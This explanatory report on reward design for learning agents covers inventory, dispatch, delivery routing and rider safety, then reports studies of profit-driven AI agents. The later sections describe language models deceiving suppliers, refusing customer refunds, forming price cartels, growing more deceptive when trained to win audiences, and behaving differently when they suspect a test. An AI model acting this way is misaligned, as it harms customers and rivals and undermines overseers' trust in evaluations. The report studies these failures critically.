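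The researchers tested the storage price on past data for 250,000 products, under 100 invented patterns of storage limits. Without the price, the agent overshot the limits by 31.4% on average. Adding it cut the overshoot to 2.4% and reduced the agent's reward by only about 1.4%. A conventional stock rule with a conventional controller overshot by 5.3% and earned slightly less than the agent with the storage price. The tests treated all products as the same size, and many of the invented limits were tighter than a real retailer would tolerate.

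### Retailers that kept their targets

Alibaba's researchers considered a cost-based reward but rejected it because the costs of too much and too little stock are hard to quantify, particularly when unmet demand is invisible (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *DeepStock*). Alibaba instead trains its agent on a weighted sum of the stockout rate (the share of days that end with no stock) and the turnover time (average stock divided by average daily sales).

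The weights again imply a price, here for holding stock. In one round of tests, cutting the stockout rate by 1 percentage point counted as much as cutting turnover time by about 2 days. For a product that sells 10 units a day, 2 days of turnover is 20 units of stock, and 1 point of stockouts is 3.65 days a year, or at most about 36 lost sales. Under this reward, keeping one unit in stock for a year is therefore as bad as losing up to 1.8 sales. If a unit costs 100 yuan and earns a profit of 20 yuan, the implied price of holding it is up to 36 yuan a year.

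Alibaba's figures imply a far lower cost of capital. The company estimates that the agent reduced stock by 350 million yuan, saving 13.3 million yuan a year, or 3.8 yuan per 100 yuan of stock. The weighting could still be right if storage, markdowns and obsolescence cost several times as much as capital, or if most customers who find a product out of stock buy something else from Alibaba. But a manager who saw the price written out might well want to check it.

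The agent did well on its own measures. In April 2025 Alibaba used it for all its imported products and 87% of its domestic ones. Turnover time was 1 day shorter for imported products and 2 days shorter for domestic ones than in a simulation of the old system under the same conditions, with no noticeable change in stockouts. By October the agent controlled more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. In an earlier pilot, turnover time fell much more, by 9.53 days, but Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, some of which would probably have improved anyway.

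Part of the success came from changing what the agent decides rather than what it is rewarded for. The agent sets a target stock level, scaled to past and forecast demand, and software orders the difference between the target and current stock. In tests on past data, an agent that chose order quantities directly ran out of stock on an additional 10.1% of days and held stock 6.1 days longer.

JD.com, another large Chinese online retailer, avoids setting weights. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, start from reference orders that minimise the value of stock while keeping lost sales below a limit. They adjust the limit until the resulting turnover matches what JD.com's managers achieved in the past. The agent earns a reward for staying close to the reference order. It also gains 1 point if its own order does better on both turnover and lost sales, loses 1 if it does worse on both, and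 neither gains nor loses a point if it improves one at the expense of the other.

Using reference orders based on managers' past decisions avoids having to put a value on a lost sale, because those decisions already imply one. If the managers habitually held too much stock, the reference orders will also lead to excess stock.

JD.com tried the agent on 331 snack products in September 2025. Compared with similar products under the existing system, turnover time was 5.27 days shorter, holding costs were 29.95% lower and the in-stock rate was 2.29% higher. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups a year earlier, the reduction in turnover time fell to 4.07 days and the in-stock improvement to 0.47%, so the evidence is considerably stronger for lower stock than for better availability. The researchers left the cost of stockouts out of the trial because they couldn't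 observe it.

### When planners overrule the software

Most retailers let staff change what the software recommends. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested how this affects profit at a car-parts retailer, where the decisions were about which products to remove from stock rather than how much to order. Overall, the merchants' overrides significantly reduced profit. The merchants made better decisions than the software for products whose sales were still growing, but worse ones for mature and declining products.

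A likely reason is that a growing product has a short sales history, so a merchant who talks to garages may know more than the data show. JD.com found something similar with promotions. In a simulation of a major sale, the agent trained on the usual reference orders ordered too little stock. After further training on a small set of experts' decisions, it cut total costs by 11.2% relative to the existing system, compared with 9.9% before the extra training. A retailer could reasonably let planners overrule the software freely for new products and big promotions, and ask them to give a reason in other cases.

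Overrides can also serve as a safeguard. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall pricing software that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny. A person would have spotted and stopped either error immediately. This safeguard requires people to step in only rarely, so it is compatible with the finding that routine overrides lose money.

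However, measured profit may understate the value of some overrides. A merchant might keep a slow-selling brake part because a garage that can't get it will take all its business elsewhere. The part's accounts would show a loss because, like Amazon's reward, they leave out the garage's goodwill. If planners record why they overrule the software, the designer can tell whether they are correcting a forecast or accounting for a cost that the reward omits.

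## Dispatch, routing and delivery: whose costs the system counts

Software that directs many drivers at once affects which drivers wait, which earn more and which take risks. Its designer therefore has to decide how much each person's time, money and safety count.

### Six ways to weight other people's time

RouteRL is a framework for simulating how human drivers and self-driving cars choose routes. In its documentation, the Coexistence Project defines six kinds of behaviour for a self-driving car by changing four weights in one reward:

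r = −(φ₁T_own + φ₂T_group + φ₃T_other + φ₄T_all)

T_own is the car's own travel time. The other three are averages, over the self-driving cars, the human drivers and everyone on the road.

Suppose there are 10 self-driving cars and 10 human drivers. One self-driving car can take the main road in 10 minutes or a detour in 12. If it takes the main road, each human driver's trip lengthens from 10 minutes to 10.5. The other self-driving cars need 10 minutes either way. The table shows the weighted travel time for each choice, and the car takes the route with the lower value.

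| Behaviour | Weights on own, group, other, all | Main road | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 12 | Main road |
| Collaborative | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 10 | 11.1 | Main road |
| Social | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 10.13 | 11.05 | Main road |
| Altruistic | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 10.25 | 10.1 | Detour |
| Competitive | 2, 0, −1, 0 | 9.5 | 14 | Main road |
| Malicious | 0, 0, −1, 0 | −10.5 | −10 | Main road |

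The detour adds 2 minutes to the car's trip and saves the human drivers 5 in total, yet the "social" car doesn't take it. Half of its reward depends on its own time and half on the average time of 20 cars, including itself, so one minute of its own time weighs as much as 21 minutes of another driver's. With 1,000 cars on the road, the ratio would be 1,001 to 1 and the car would be effectively selfish. The "altruistic" car counts everyone's minutes equally, including its own, so its reward reflects the social cost of travel time rather than the private cost.

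### Matching drivers with passengers

Ride-hailing companies already use reinforcement learning in live service. Lyft, a US company, adopted it in all its markets in 2021, as Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues describe in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023). Every few seconds, Lyft's software scores each possible pairing of a waiting request with an available driver and chooses the set of matches with the highest total score.

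Sending the nearest driver can be a mistake. Suppose driver B is two minutes from a passenger and driver A is three minutes away. A minute later, a second passenger, five minutes from B and ten from A, requests a ride. If B has already gone to the first passenger, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total, while the opposite assignment would have taken 8.

Lyft's learning system also considers where each trip leaves the driver. The score for a match is

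Δ = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p is the chance that the trip is cancelled, d is its duration and γ is the discount factor. V(s) is the amount a driver who is free at this place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours, and V(s′) is the same estimate for the destination. Suppose V(s) is $80, and ignore discounting and cancellations. A $20 trip to a quiet suburb where V is $60 scores 0. A $15 trip to an airport where V is $90 scores 25, so the software ranks the cheaper trip higher. The software continually updates its estimates of V from the fares drivers earn.

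Azagirre and colleagues describe the reward as the driver's earnings but calculate it from the trip fare. The two would lead to the same matches if Lyft always kept the same share of the fare, but not if the share varied between trips. The reward leaves out the driver's fuel, and it reflects a passenger's wait only if the wait makes a cancellation more likely or takes up the driver's time.

Lyft tested the system by switching whole regions back and forth between the old and new software for weeks. It couldn't test the system on half its drivers, because both halves would have served the same passengers and affected each other's results. Drivers took two to three hours to spread out differently after a switch, so a fair comparison needed periods of more than four hours. The researchers also discarded data from around each switch.

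Under the new software, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%. The cancellation rate fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

Passengers and Lyft clearly gained. Azagirre and colleagues say drivers gained too, because they served millions more passengers, but report no figure for drivers' pay, which the reward was supposed to raise. Even if total pay rose, hourly pay might not, since better matching could attract more drivers to share the fares. A trial that switches between the two systems every few hours can't detect this, because people decide whether to drive for Lyft based on their experience of both.

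The Chinese company DiDi did measure drivers' income. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes its system, in which the reward is a running average of recent fares in the area where the trip starts. Averaging smooths out temporary discounts and bonuses. The matching score also accounts for the chance of cancellation and can include a penalty for a long pickup. For two weeks, DiDi alternated every three hours between this system and a conventional one that ignored future rewards.

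| City | Requests, millions | Change in drivers' total income | Change in share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average weighted by requests | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

Cities I and II account for 86% of the requests, so they largely determine the average. If each city counted equally, the average rise in income would be 0.58%. In City VI, drivers earned slightly more while passengers completed fewer trips, so a reward based on fares can go up as the service gets worse. The results for the smaller cities may be due to chance, as the researchers give no margins of error. They suspect that looking ahead adds little to making the best match available now when there are few drivers and passengers.

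The true effect in the large cities may be bigger than the trial showed. If DiDi's drivers took as long to redistribute themselves as Lyft's, much of each three-hour period still reflected the previous system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the modest gains to the strength of DiDi's existing software.

A total also doesn't show how income is divided among drivers or waiting among passengers. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) uses a different reward for each side of the market. Its agent minimises the distance to passengers in quiet periods and maximises drivers' total fares at busy times. *HCRide* (2025) adds a reward for equal waiting times between and within districts, and treats drivers' preferences as constraints. On two datasets, it improved both kinds of fairness by more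 than 5% and efficiency by 2% over earlier methods, so making waiting times fairer doesn't always make the service less efficient.

### Electric lorries competing for chargers

Lorries in an electric fleet can also delay each other at charging stations. *Prospective Action-Resource Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Electric HGV Fleets* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 lorries driving 794 kilometres from Folkestone to Glasgow, past 32 charging stations. Fast charging costs £1 per kilowatt-hour and slow charging costs 15 to 36 pence. Drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel and an 11-hour rest after nine. With these stops, the 9.7-hour drive would take 21.4 hours even if a lorry never waited for a charger.

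All the lorries share one reward, which gives points for progress and for getting the whole fleet to Glasgow. It deducts points for time, electricity costs, queueing, the number of charging stops and starting to charge when the battery is already fairly full. The reward leaves out the driver's wage and payment for the freight, so electricity is the only real cost and the other terms are proxies.

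Xu and colleagues trained five versions of PPO on this reward. The table compares three of them with a schedule that conventional optimisation software chose from a limited set of plans. In IPPO, each lorry learns separately. MAPPO adds a shared estimate of the fleet's future reward. HGC-PPO, the team's own method, calculates the near-term consequences of each possible action and gives each lorry information about which chargers the others may use.

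| Method | Last lorry arrives after | Electricity cost per lorry | Queueing per lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGC-PPO | 24.9 hours | £504 | 7.2 hours |
| MAPPO | 24.7 hours | £563 | Similar to HGC-PPO |
| IPPO | 25.2 hours | £662 | Lowest of the learning methods |
| Conventional schedule | 26.7 hours | £541 | 9.0 hours |

IPPO's lorries queued least and made the fewest charging stops, yet they finished later than HGC-PPO's and cost £158 more each. Their electricity cost about £1 per kilowatt-hour, which suggests they relied almost entirely on fast chargers.

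Queueing time is a poor proxy here because it can count towards a driver's legal rest. A lorry that waits for a slow charger during the 11-hour rest may lose no time, and it gets cheaper electricity, but the reward still penalises the wait. Every learning method was trained on this same reward, so the experiment compares the methods but can't show what a better reward would have achieved.

Xu and colleagues report the results separately because they know of no validated way to convert one into another. Putting a price on time would settle most of the comparison. MAPPO's last lorry arrived 13 minutes before HGC-PPO's, but MAPPO cost £59 more per lorry. Even if every lorry arrived 13 minutes earlier, the extra spending would be worthwhile only if an hour of a lorry's time were worth more than £267. That is several times the 70 euros an hour assumed earlier for a truck and its driver.

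HGC-PPO also had the lowest average cost and completion time on six routes it had not trained on, with fleets of 5 to 20 lorries. The difference in completion time between HGC-PPO and MAPPO was not statistically significant.

### Parcel routes that experienced drivers would choose

Amazon's delivery drivers often depart from the routes its software plans. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition to learn from the routes drivers take instead. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final stage.

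The organisers released 6,112 past routes from Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston for training, and another 3,072 for testing, according to *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023). Amazon had rated 2,718 of the training routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low.

An entry scored well if its routes resembled routes that experienced drivers had driven well, even if a shorter route existed. The score compared the order of the stops and took into account the travel time between stops that were out of place. Swapping two houses on the same street therefore worsened the score less than swapping two on opposite sides of town. An exact copy of the driver's route scored zero, the best possible result.

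Cook, Held and Helsgaun won the top prize with an early version of the method in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). They looked for regularities in drivers' past routes, such as finishing one delivery zone before starting the next, and turned these into rules with penalties for breaking them. Their software then uses conventional route planning to improve a complete route, repeatedly rearranging parts of it to reduce the penalties or, where the penalties are equal, the travel time.

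On the high-quality routes with no failed deliveries, drivers' tours took on average 12.9% longer than the quickest possible ones. If the quickest tour takes three hours of driving, that adds about 23 minutes. The longer drive is worthwhile if it saves more time than that on looking for parking, walking between doors or searching the van for parcels. Drivers know where they can stop, when a street is jammed and which customers they can serve from one parking space, none of which appears in a table of travel times.

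The competition was based on the assumption that good drivers deviate for good reasons, although merchants' overrides at the car-parts retailer had lowered profit on average. Its data can't fully test this assumption. Drivers started from Amazon's suggested routes, so their own routes partly reflect the software. Also, *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) found that two kinds of out-of-order moves between zones were only about 3% and 6% more common on medium-quality routes than on high-quality ones. That is weak evidence that keeping the zones in order makes a route better.

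*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the competition ignored the total cost of the route, though reducing it is one of the industry's main goals. A planner rewarded only for matching drivers' routes also copies their bad habits and gets no reward for finding better routes. Amazon could learn more by recording the length of the whole shift, including parking and walking, and rewarding the software for shortening it.

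### Food delivery against the clock

Chinese food delivery platforms set a deadline for each order, and for years riders lost money when they missed it. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published the results of a six-month investigation into how this affected riders. Chuang (2020), a journal on Chinese capitalism, translated the article into English. A former station manager for Meituan, one of the two largest platforms, recalled that the longest time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018.

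Thirty-eight minutes for 3 kilometres is less generous than it sounds, because it includes the wait while the restaurant cooks and riders usually carry several orders at once. Late riders risked bad reviews, pay cuts and dismissal. One rider in Shanghai said that riding against the traffic saved him about five minutes per delivery. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver.

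Deadlines based on past delivery times can make the problem worse. When riders run red lights to arrive on time, the recorded times are shorter than a safe trip would take, and the next deadline may be shorter as a result. This is similar to the error of the shop that mistook its sales for demand and ordered less each season.

Riders and passers-by bore much of the harm. In Shanghai, traffic accidents involving delivery services killed five people and injured 324 in the first half of 2019, as Yao reports in *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons*. These figures don't include the number of deliveries, so we can't tell from them how much of the danger came from the deadlines. Riders often blame the deadlines. In *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, an analysis of riders' own words, running red lights was one of the most prominent topics. Many riders said they would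 stop breaking the rules if they had enough time.

Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, list piece-rate pay and long hours, as well as deadlines, among the conditions that may increase injuries. A rider who is paid per order has a reason to hurry even when nothing is late.

### From late fines to red-light pauses

The day after the *Renwu* article appeared, Meituan apologised and promised riders an extra eight minutes per delivery, lower penalties and more time in dangerous weather (Caixin Global, 2020). Its rival Ele.me let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, which critics saw as passing the responsibility to customers.

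Meituan stopped fining its dedicated riders for late deliveries in a 2022 trial and began testing a points system to replace fines for its freelance riders in December 2024, according to the business reporter 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*. Riders lose points for late deliveries, and those who lose too many must take training or stop work for a while. The system now covers the whole country.

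The time targets remained after the fines ended. In July 2026 a rider told national radio that platforms still set on-time targets for each area and station, and that missing them could affect pay. The same report, 中国之声's *全国首创！江苏苏州外卖骑手等红灯不计入配送时间* (2026), quotes riders who said more than half their orders would be late if they never ran a red light.

A newer measure extends the delivery deadline. On 31 July 2026, Meituan and the traffic police in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, introduced a "red-light pause" at 1,100 junctions. The police share live traffic-light data, and Meituan combines it with each rider's location to measure the time spent waiting at red lights. It adds that time to the deadline of every order the rider is carrying. Nearby Wuxi introduced the pause at 4,253 junctions in August.

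Food-delivery deadlines already included an average allowance for red lights, according to the state television report *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (央视新闻, 2026). But a rider who ran a light kept the allowance and saved the waiting time. Now riders get the extra time only if they wait, so running a light no longer helps them meet the deadline. They can still earn more by running lights, because it leaves them more time for other orders and they are paid per order.

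Early results are encouraging but limited. The manager of one Suzhou station said that red-light running there had fallen by 20.9% from the previous month, the local outlet 紫牛新闻 reported in *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办* (2026). He was speaking at a Meituan event 20 days after the launch. Riders get the extra time only when navigation is on, because without it the software can't determine whether they are waiting to go straight or turn. Some experienced riders know the streets and leave navigation off.

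Suzhou's 65,000 to 70,000 delivery riders still had more than 6,800 accidents in the first half of 2026, or about one for every ten riders. *配送遇红灯计时即暂停，骑手“超时焦虑”迎来新解* (工人日报 [Workers' Daily], 2026) reports that an earlier programme, in which Meituan and the police shared data on violations and retrained offenders, had already cut accidents per million orders by 41%. The article doesn't compare Suzhou with other cities.

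Cities without live traffic-light data could use simpler measures, such as setting longer deadlines or assigning fewer orders at a time. Platforms already allow more time in bad weather. In Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a Tianjin rider said that orders with a 30-minute limit got about 50 minutes in heavy rain. Platforms have also begun to show customers a range of arrival times rather than an exact minute, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026).

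A platform that gives its riders more time may lose customers to faster rivals, so rules shared by all platforms can work where one company's restraint would not. By 10 November 2026, 18 large Chinese platforms had signed agreements with labour representatives on pay and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers. Meituan and Taobao's delivery service agreed to end late fines completely. DiDi's agreement refers to the local hourly minimum wage, a protection for individual drivers that a reward based on total fares doesn't provide.

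The government has also proposed binding rules. Tang's *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (2026) reports that draft regulations published in October 2026 would restrict fines, require human review of major algorithmic decisions and deduct workers' equipment costs from their pay before comparing it with the minimum wage. Platforms could then no longer count the money riders spend on their scooters towards the minimum. Analysts in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warn that financial pressure on the platforms and enforcement difficulties could limit the rules' effect.

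## What goes wrong when profit itself is the goal

An agent that is good at making money may harm other people in the process, much as food-delivery platforms once put their riders' safety at risk. Some of the evidence comes from agents trained with profit or winning customers as the reward, which largely determines their behaviour. The rest comes from language models instructed to make money. These models have already learned other habits, such as being helpful, so if one cheats a supplier, the instruction may not be the only cause.

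### Pricing agents that learned not to compete

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers of similar products competing for the same customers. Each seller was a Q-learning agent, which keeps a table of the total future profit it expects from each price in each situation. In every round, the agents simultaneously chose one of 15 prices each, and each received its own profit as the reward. They could remember the previous round's prices, but they could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate.

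A unit costs 1 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price, at which neither would gain by changing its price alone, is about 1.47, and each seller earns 0.223 per round. If the two acted as a monopoly, they would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the agents got from one to the other:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

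The two agents usually reached a Δ of 70% to 90%, which corresponds to prices of about 1.70 to 1.80. With three sellers Δ fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. The experiment's demand formula shows why this deters undercutting. If both sellers charge 1.77, each earns 0.321 per round. A seller that drops to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.77 earns 0.351 for one round. If both then charge the competitive price for a round, each earns 0.223. That round costs the undercutter more than three times what it gained.

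Buyers lose more than the sellers gain. By the same formula, when the price rises from the competitive level to 1.77, buyers lose 0.266 per round and the two sellers together gain 0.196. The agents maximised their reward, which did not count the buyers' losses.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would take nearly five years to get through 500,000. It could train its agent in a simulator first, but only against simulated rivals. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also objects to the use of Q-learning in most of the experiments, because it found no evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices. The paper cites experiments in which Q-learning agents showed no collusion once they tried enough random prices. Some of the high prices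 may therefore come from agents that stopped experimenting too early.

How agents learn also affects the prices they set. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a 2022 result in which agents that learn only from the prices they actually charge can keep prices close to the monopoly level. Agents that also calculate what other prices would have earned set competitive prices. This makes sense because a seller that calculates the effect of a small price cut will nearly always find that it would have raised its profit in that round.

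Other results suggest that the problem is not limited to Calvano's setup. *Learning to Charge More* shows that Q-learning sellers can, with positive probability, get stuck at high prices forever without necessarily punishing anyone. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a proof that prices can approach the monopoly level even when neither seller's algorithm can make threats. It also cites experiments in which language models reached high prices on their own, and in which harmless-looking changes to their instructions greatly altered the result. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is.

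The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had bought it from sudden changes in how they set prices. An early version of their study found that margins rose by 9% to 28%, according to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that is an extra 1 to 3 cents. Margins rose only in markets with more than one station. Better estimates of what drivers would pay should also have raised margins at stations without a nearby competitor, so the pattern points to weaker competition. It doesn't show whether the software learned to punish price cuts, or even whether it used reinforcement learning.

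### Models trained to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write the version most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

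A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for false or harmful content. The table shows the variant that learned from the audience's thoughts. The win rate is how far above 50% the trained model scored against the untrained version.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate, points | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
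| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou measured several kinds of harmful content for both variants, and the rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. The models became more deceptive overall even though they were instructed to be truthful.

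The increases differ greatly in size. Qwen's social media posts were nearly three times as likely to contain false information after training. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 per thousand to 26, which could be chance. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3% rise in sales had only a 5.7% rise in deception.

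Most of the gain in sales did not come from the false claims that GPT-4o caught. Only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches were misleading. Even if all of those pitches won, and would otherwise have won half the time, they would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.93-point rise in win rate. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons. A seller could probably have penalised false claims and kept most of the benefit. El and Zou's reward had no such penalty, and the simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't return it and complain.

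### Models told to make money

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the company Andon Labs, has a language model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location, and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The instructions include the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. The models don't learn from the balance during the test, so any misconduct comes from following an instruction rather than from training on this reward.

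Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and compares them with earlier models.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
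| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

The model that earned the most never lied, so cheating wasn't necessary to do well. But in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less.

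Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also said it had worked with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

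Customers had trouble getting refunds. Opus 5 paid out $8.54 across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A refund lowers the balance immediately. In a real shop, refusing one could lose the customer, but an agent judged on one year's balance has little reason to care about customers who would have come back after that year.

The models also harmed their rivals. In a game that Reece (2026) describes, quoting TechCrunch, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then sold its own for $2.14. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of water to $3 and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Unlike Calvano's agents, these models fixed prices by writing to each other, and they often broke their agreements, with Opus 5 breaking 11 truces.

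Some models did things that their own output described as wrong. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In other simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to do so. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoided what was easy to detect rather than what was most harmful.

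Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. Models that recognise a test may therefore behave worse than they would with real people, or better if they think someone is checking their conduct. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that a later version, Fable 5.2, remembered the paper about the benchmark and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished 12th.

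### Real shops and real money

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office to find out how well the simulated results carried over to the physical world. The shop lost money in the first phase because the agent made mistakes and gave discounts that customers could exploit, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The agent was too easy on its customers rather than too hard, perhaps because training had made it eager to help whoever was talking to it. Results improved in the second phase, but Anthropic can't tell which change helped because it had changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together.

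Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines that the company had installed by then in the offices of AI and related companies. Customers could message the agent on Slack. Many of them worked in AI, so they were probably quicker than the public to see ways of tricking the agent, and more eager to try them.

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, gave agents far more freedom. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and 77 hours to make a profit (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*), but all 15 lost money.

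| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The model that sold nothing and spent little ranked first, just as a parked truck loses less money than a badly driven one. Few businesses make a profit in three days, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would run a company best. It does show how much the length of the test matters when profit is the only score.

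### Why strong incentives draw effort away from everything else

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, tying pay closely to those parts takes effort away from the rest. Weak incentives, or even a fixed wage, may then work better.

Suppose a shop assistant divides an eight-hour day between selling and helping customers with problems. Each activity is worth 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour of each is worth the most. On a fixed wage, the assistant doesn't mind how the day is divided, so they follow the manager's request to spend four hours on each. This is worth 40 to the shop. If the manager pays a commission on sales, the assistant spends all eight hours selling. The value of selling rises, but the shop loses the 20 it got from helping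 customers, so the total falls to about 28.

Vending-Bench has the same structure. The balance measures sales and purchase costs precisely but does not measure honesty towards suppliers. An agent that refuses a refund raises its balance at the expense of conduct that the balance does not measure.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy, a fixed wage, doesn't transfer directly to a trained agent. It works because employees have other motives, such as pride in the job or a wish to be fair. A pricing agent has none, and halving its whole reward leaves its best policy unchanged. A designer has to weaken the incentive in another way, such as stopping training early or penalising the agent for departing from a trusted policy. For a language model that already has other habits, a gentler instruction might be enough. Andon Labs could test this by running the same models with instructions that also mention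 fair dealing.

### A reward as an incomplete contract

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to an employment contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). No contract covers everything, because nobody can foresee every situation or describe every duty in a way that a court could check. An employer who pays a worker to carry boxes across a room does not need a clause about the vase in the way, because everyone understands that walking around it is part of the job. Courts, customs and other people's opinions fill the gaps in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has just the written terms, so it knocks the vase over.

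On this view, a list of prices will never be complete, however long it is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that designers build agents that can work out what a community's norms require and act on them, as a person does when starting a new job. Language models can partly do this because they were trained on a great deal of text about what people consider fair. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors anyway. It lacked a reason to follow the norm, which more knowledge of the law would not have supplied.

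### The argument that any fixed outcome goal becomes dangerous

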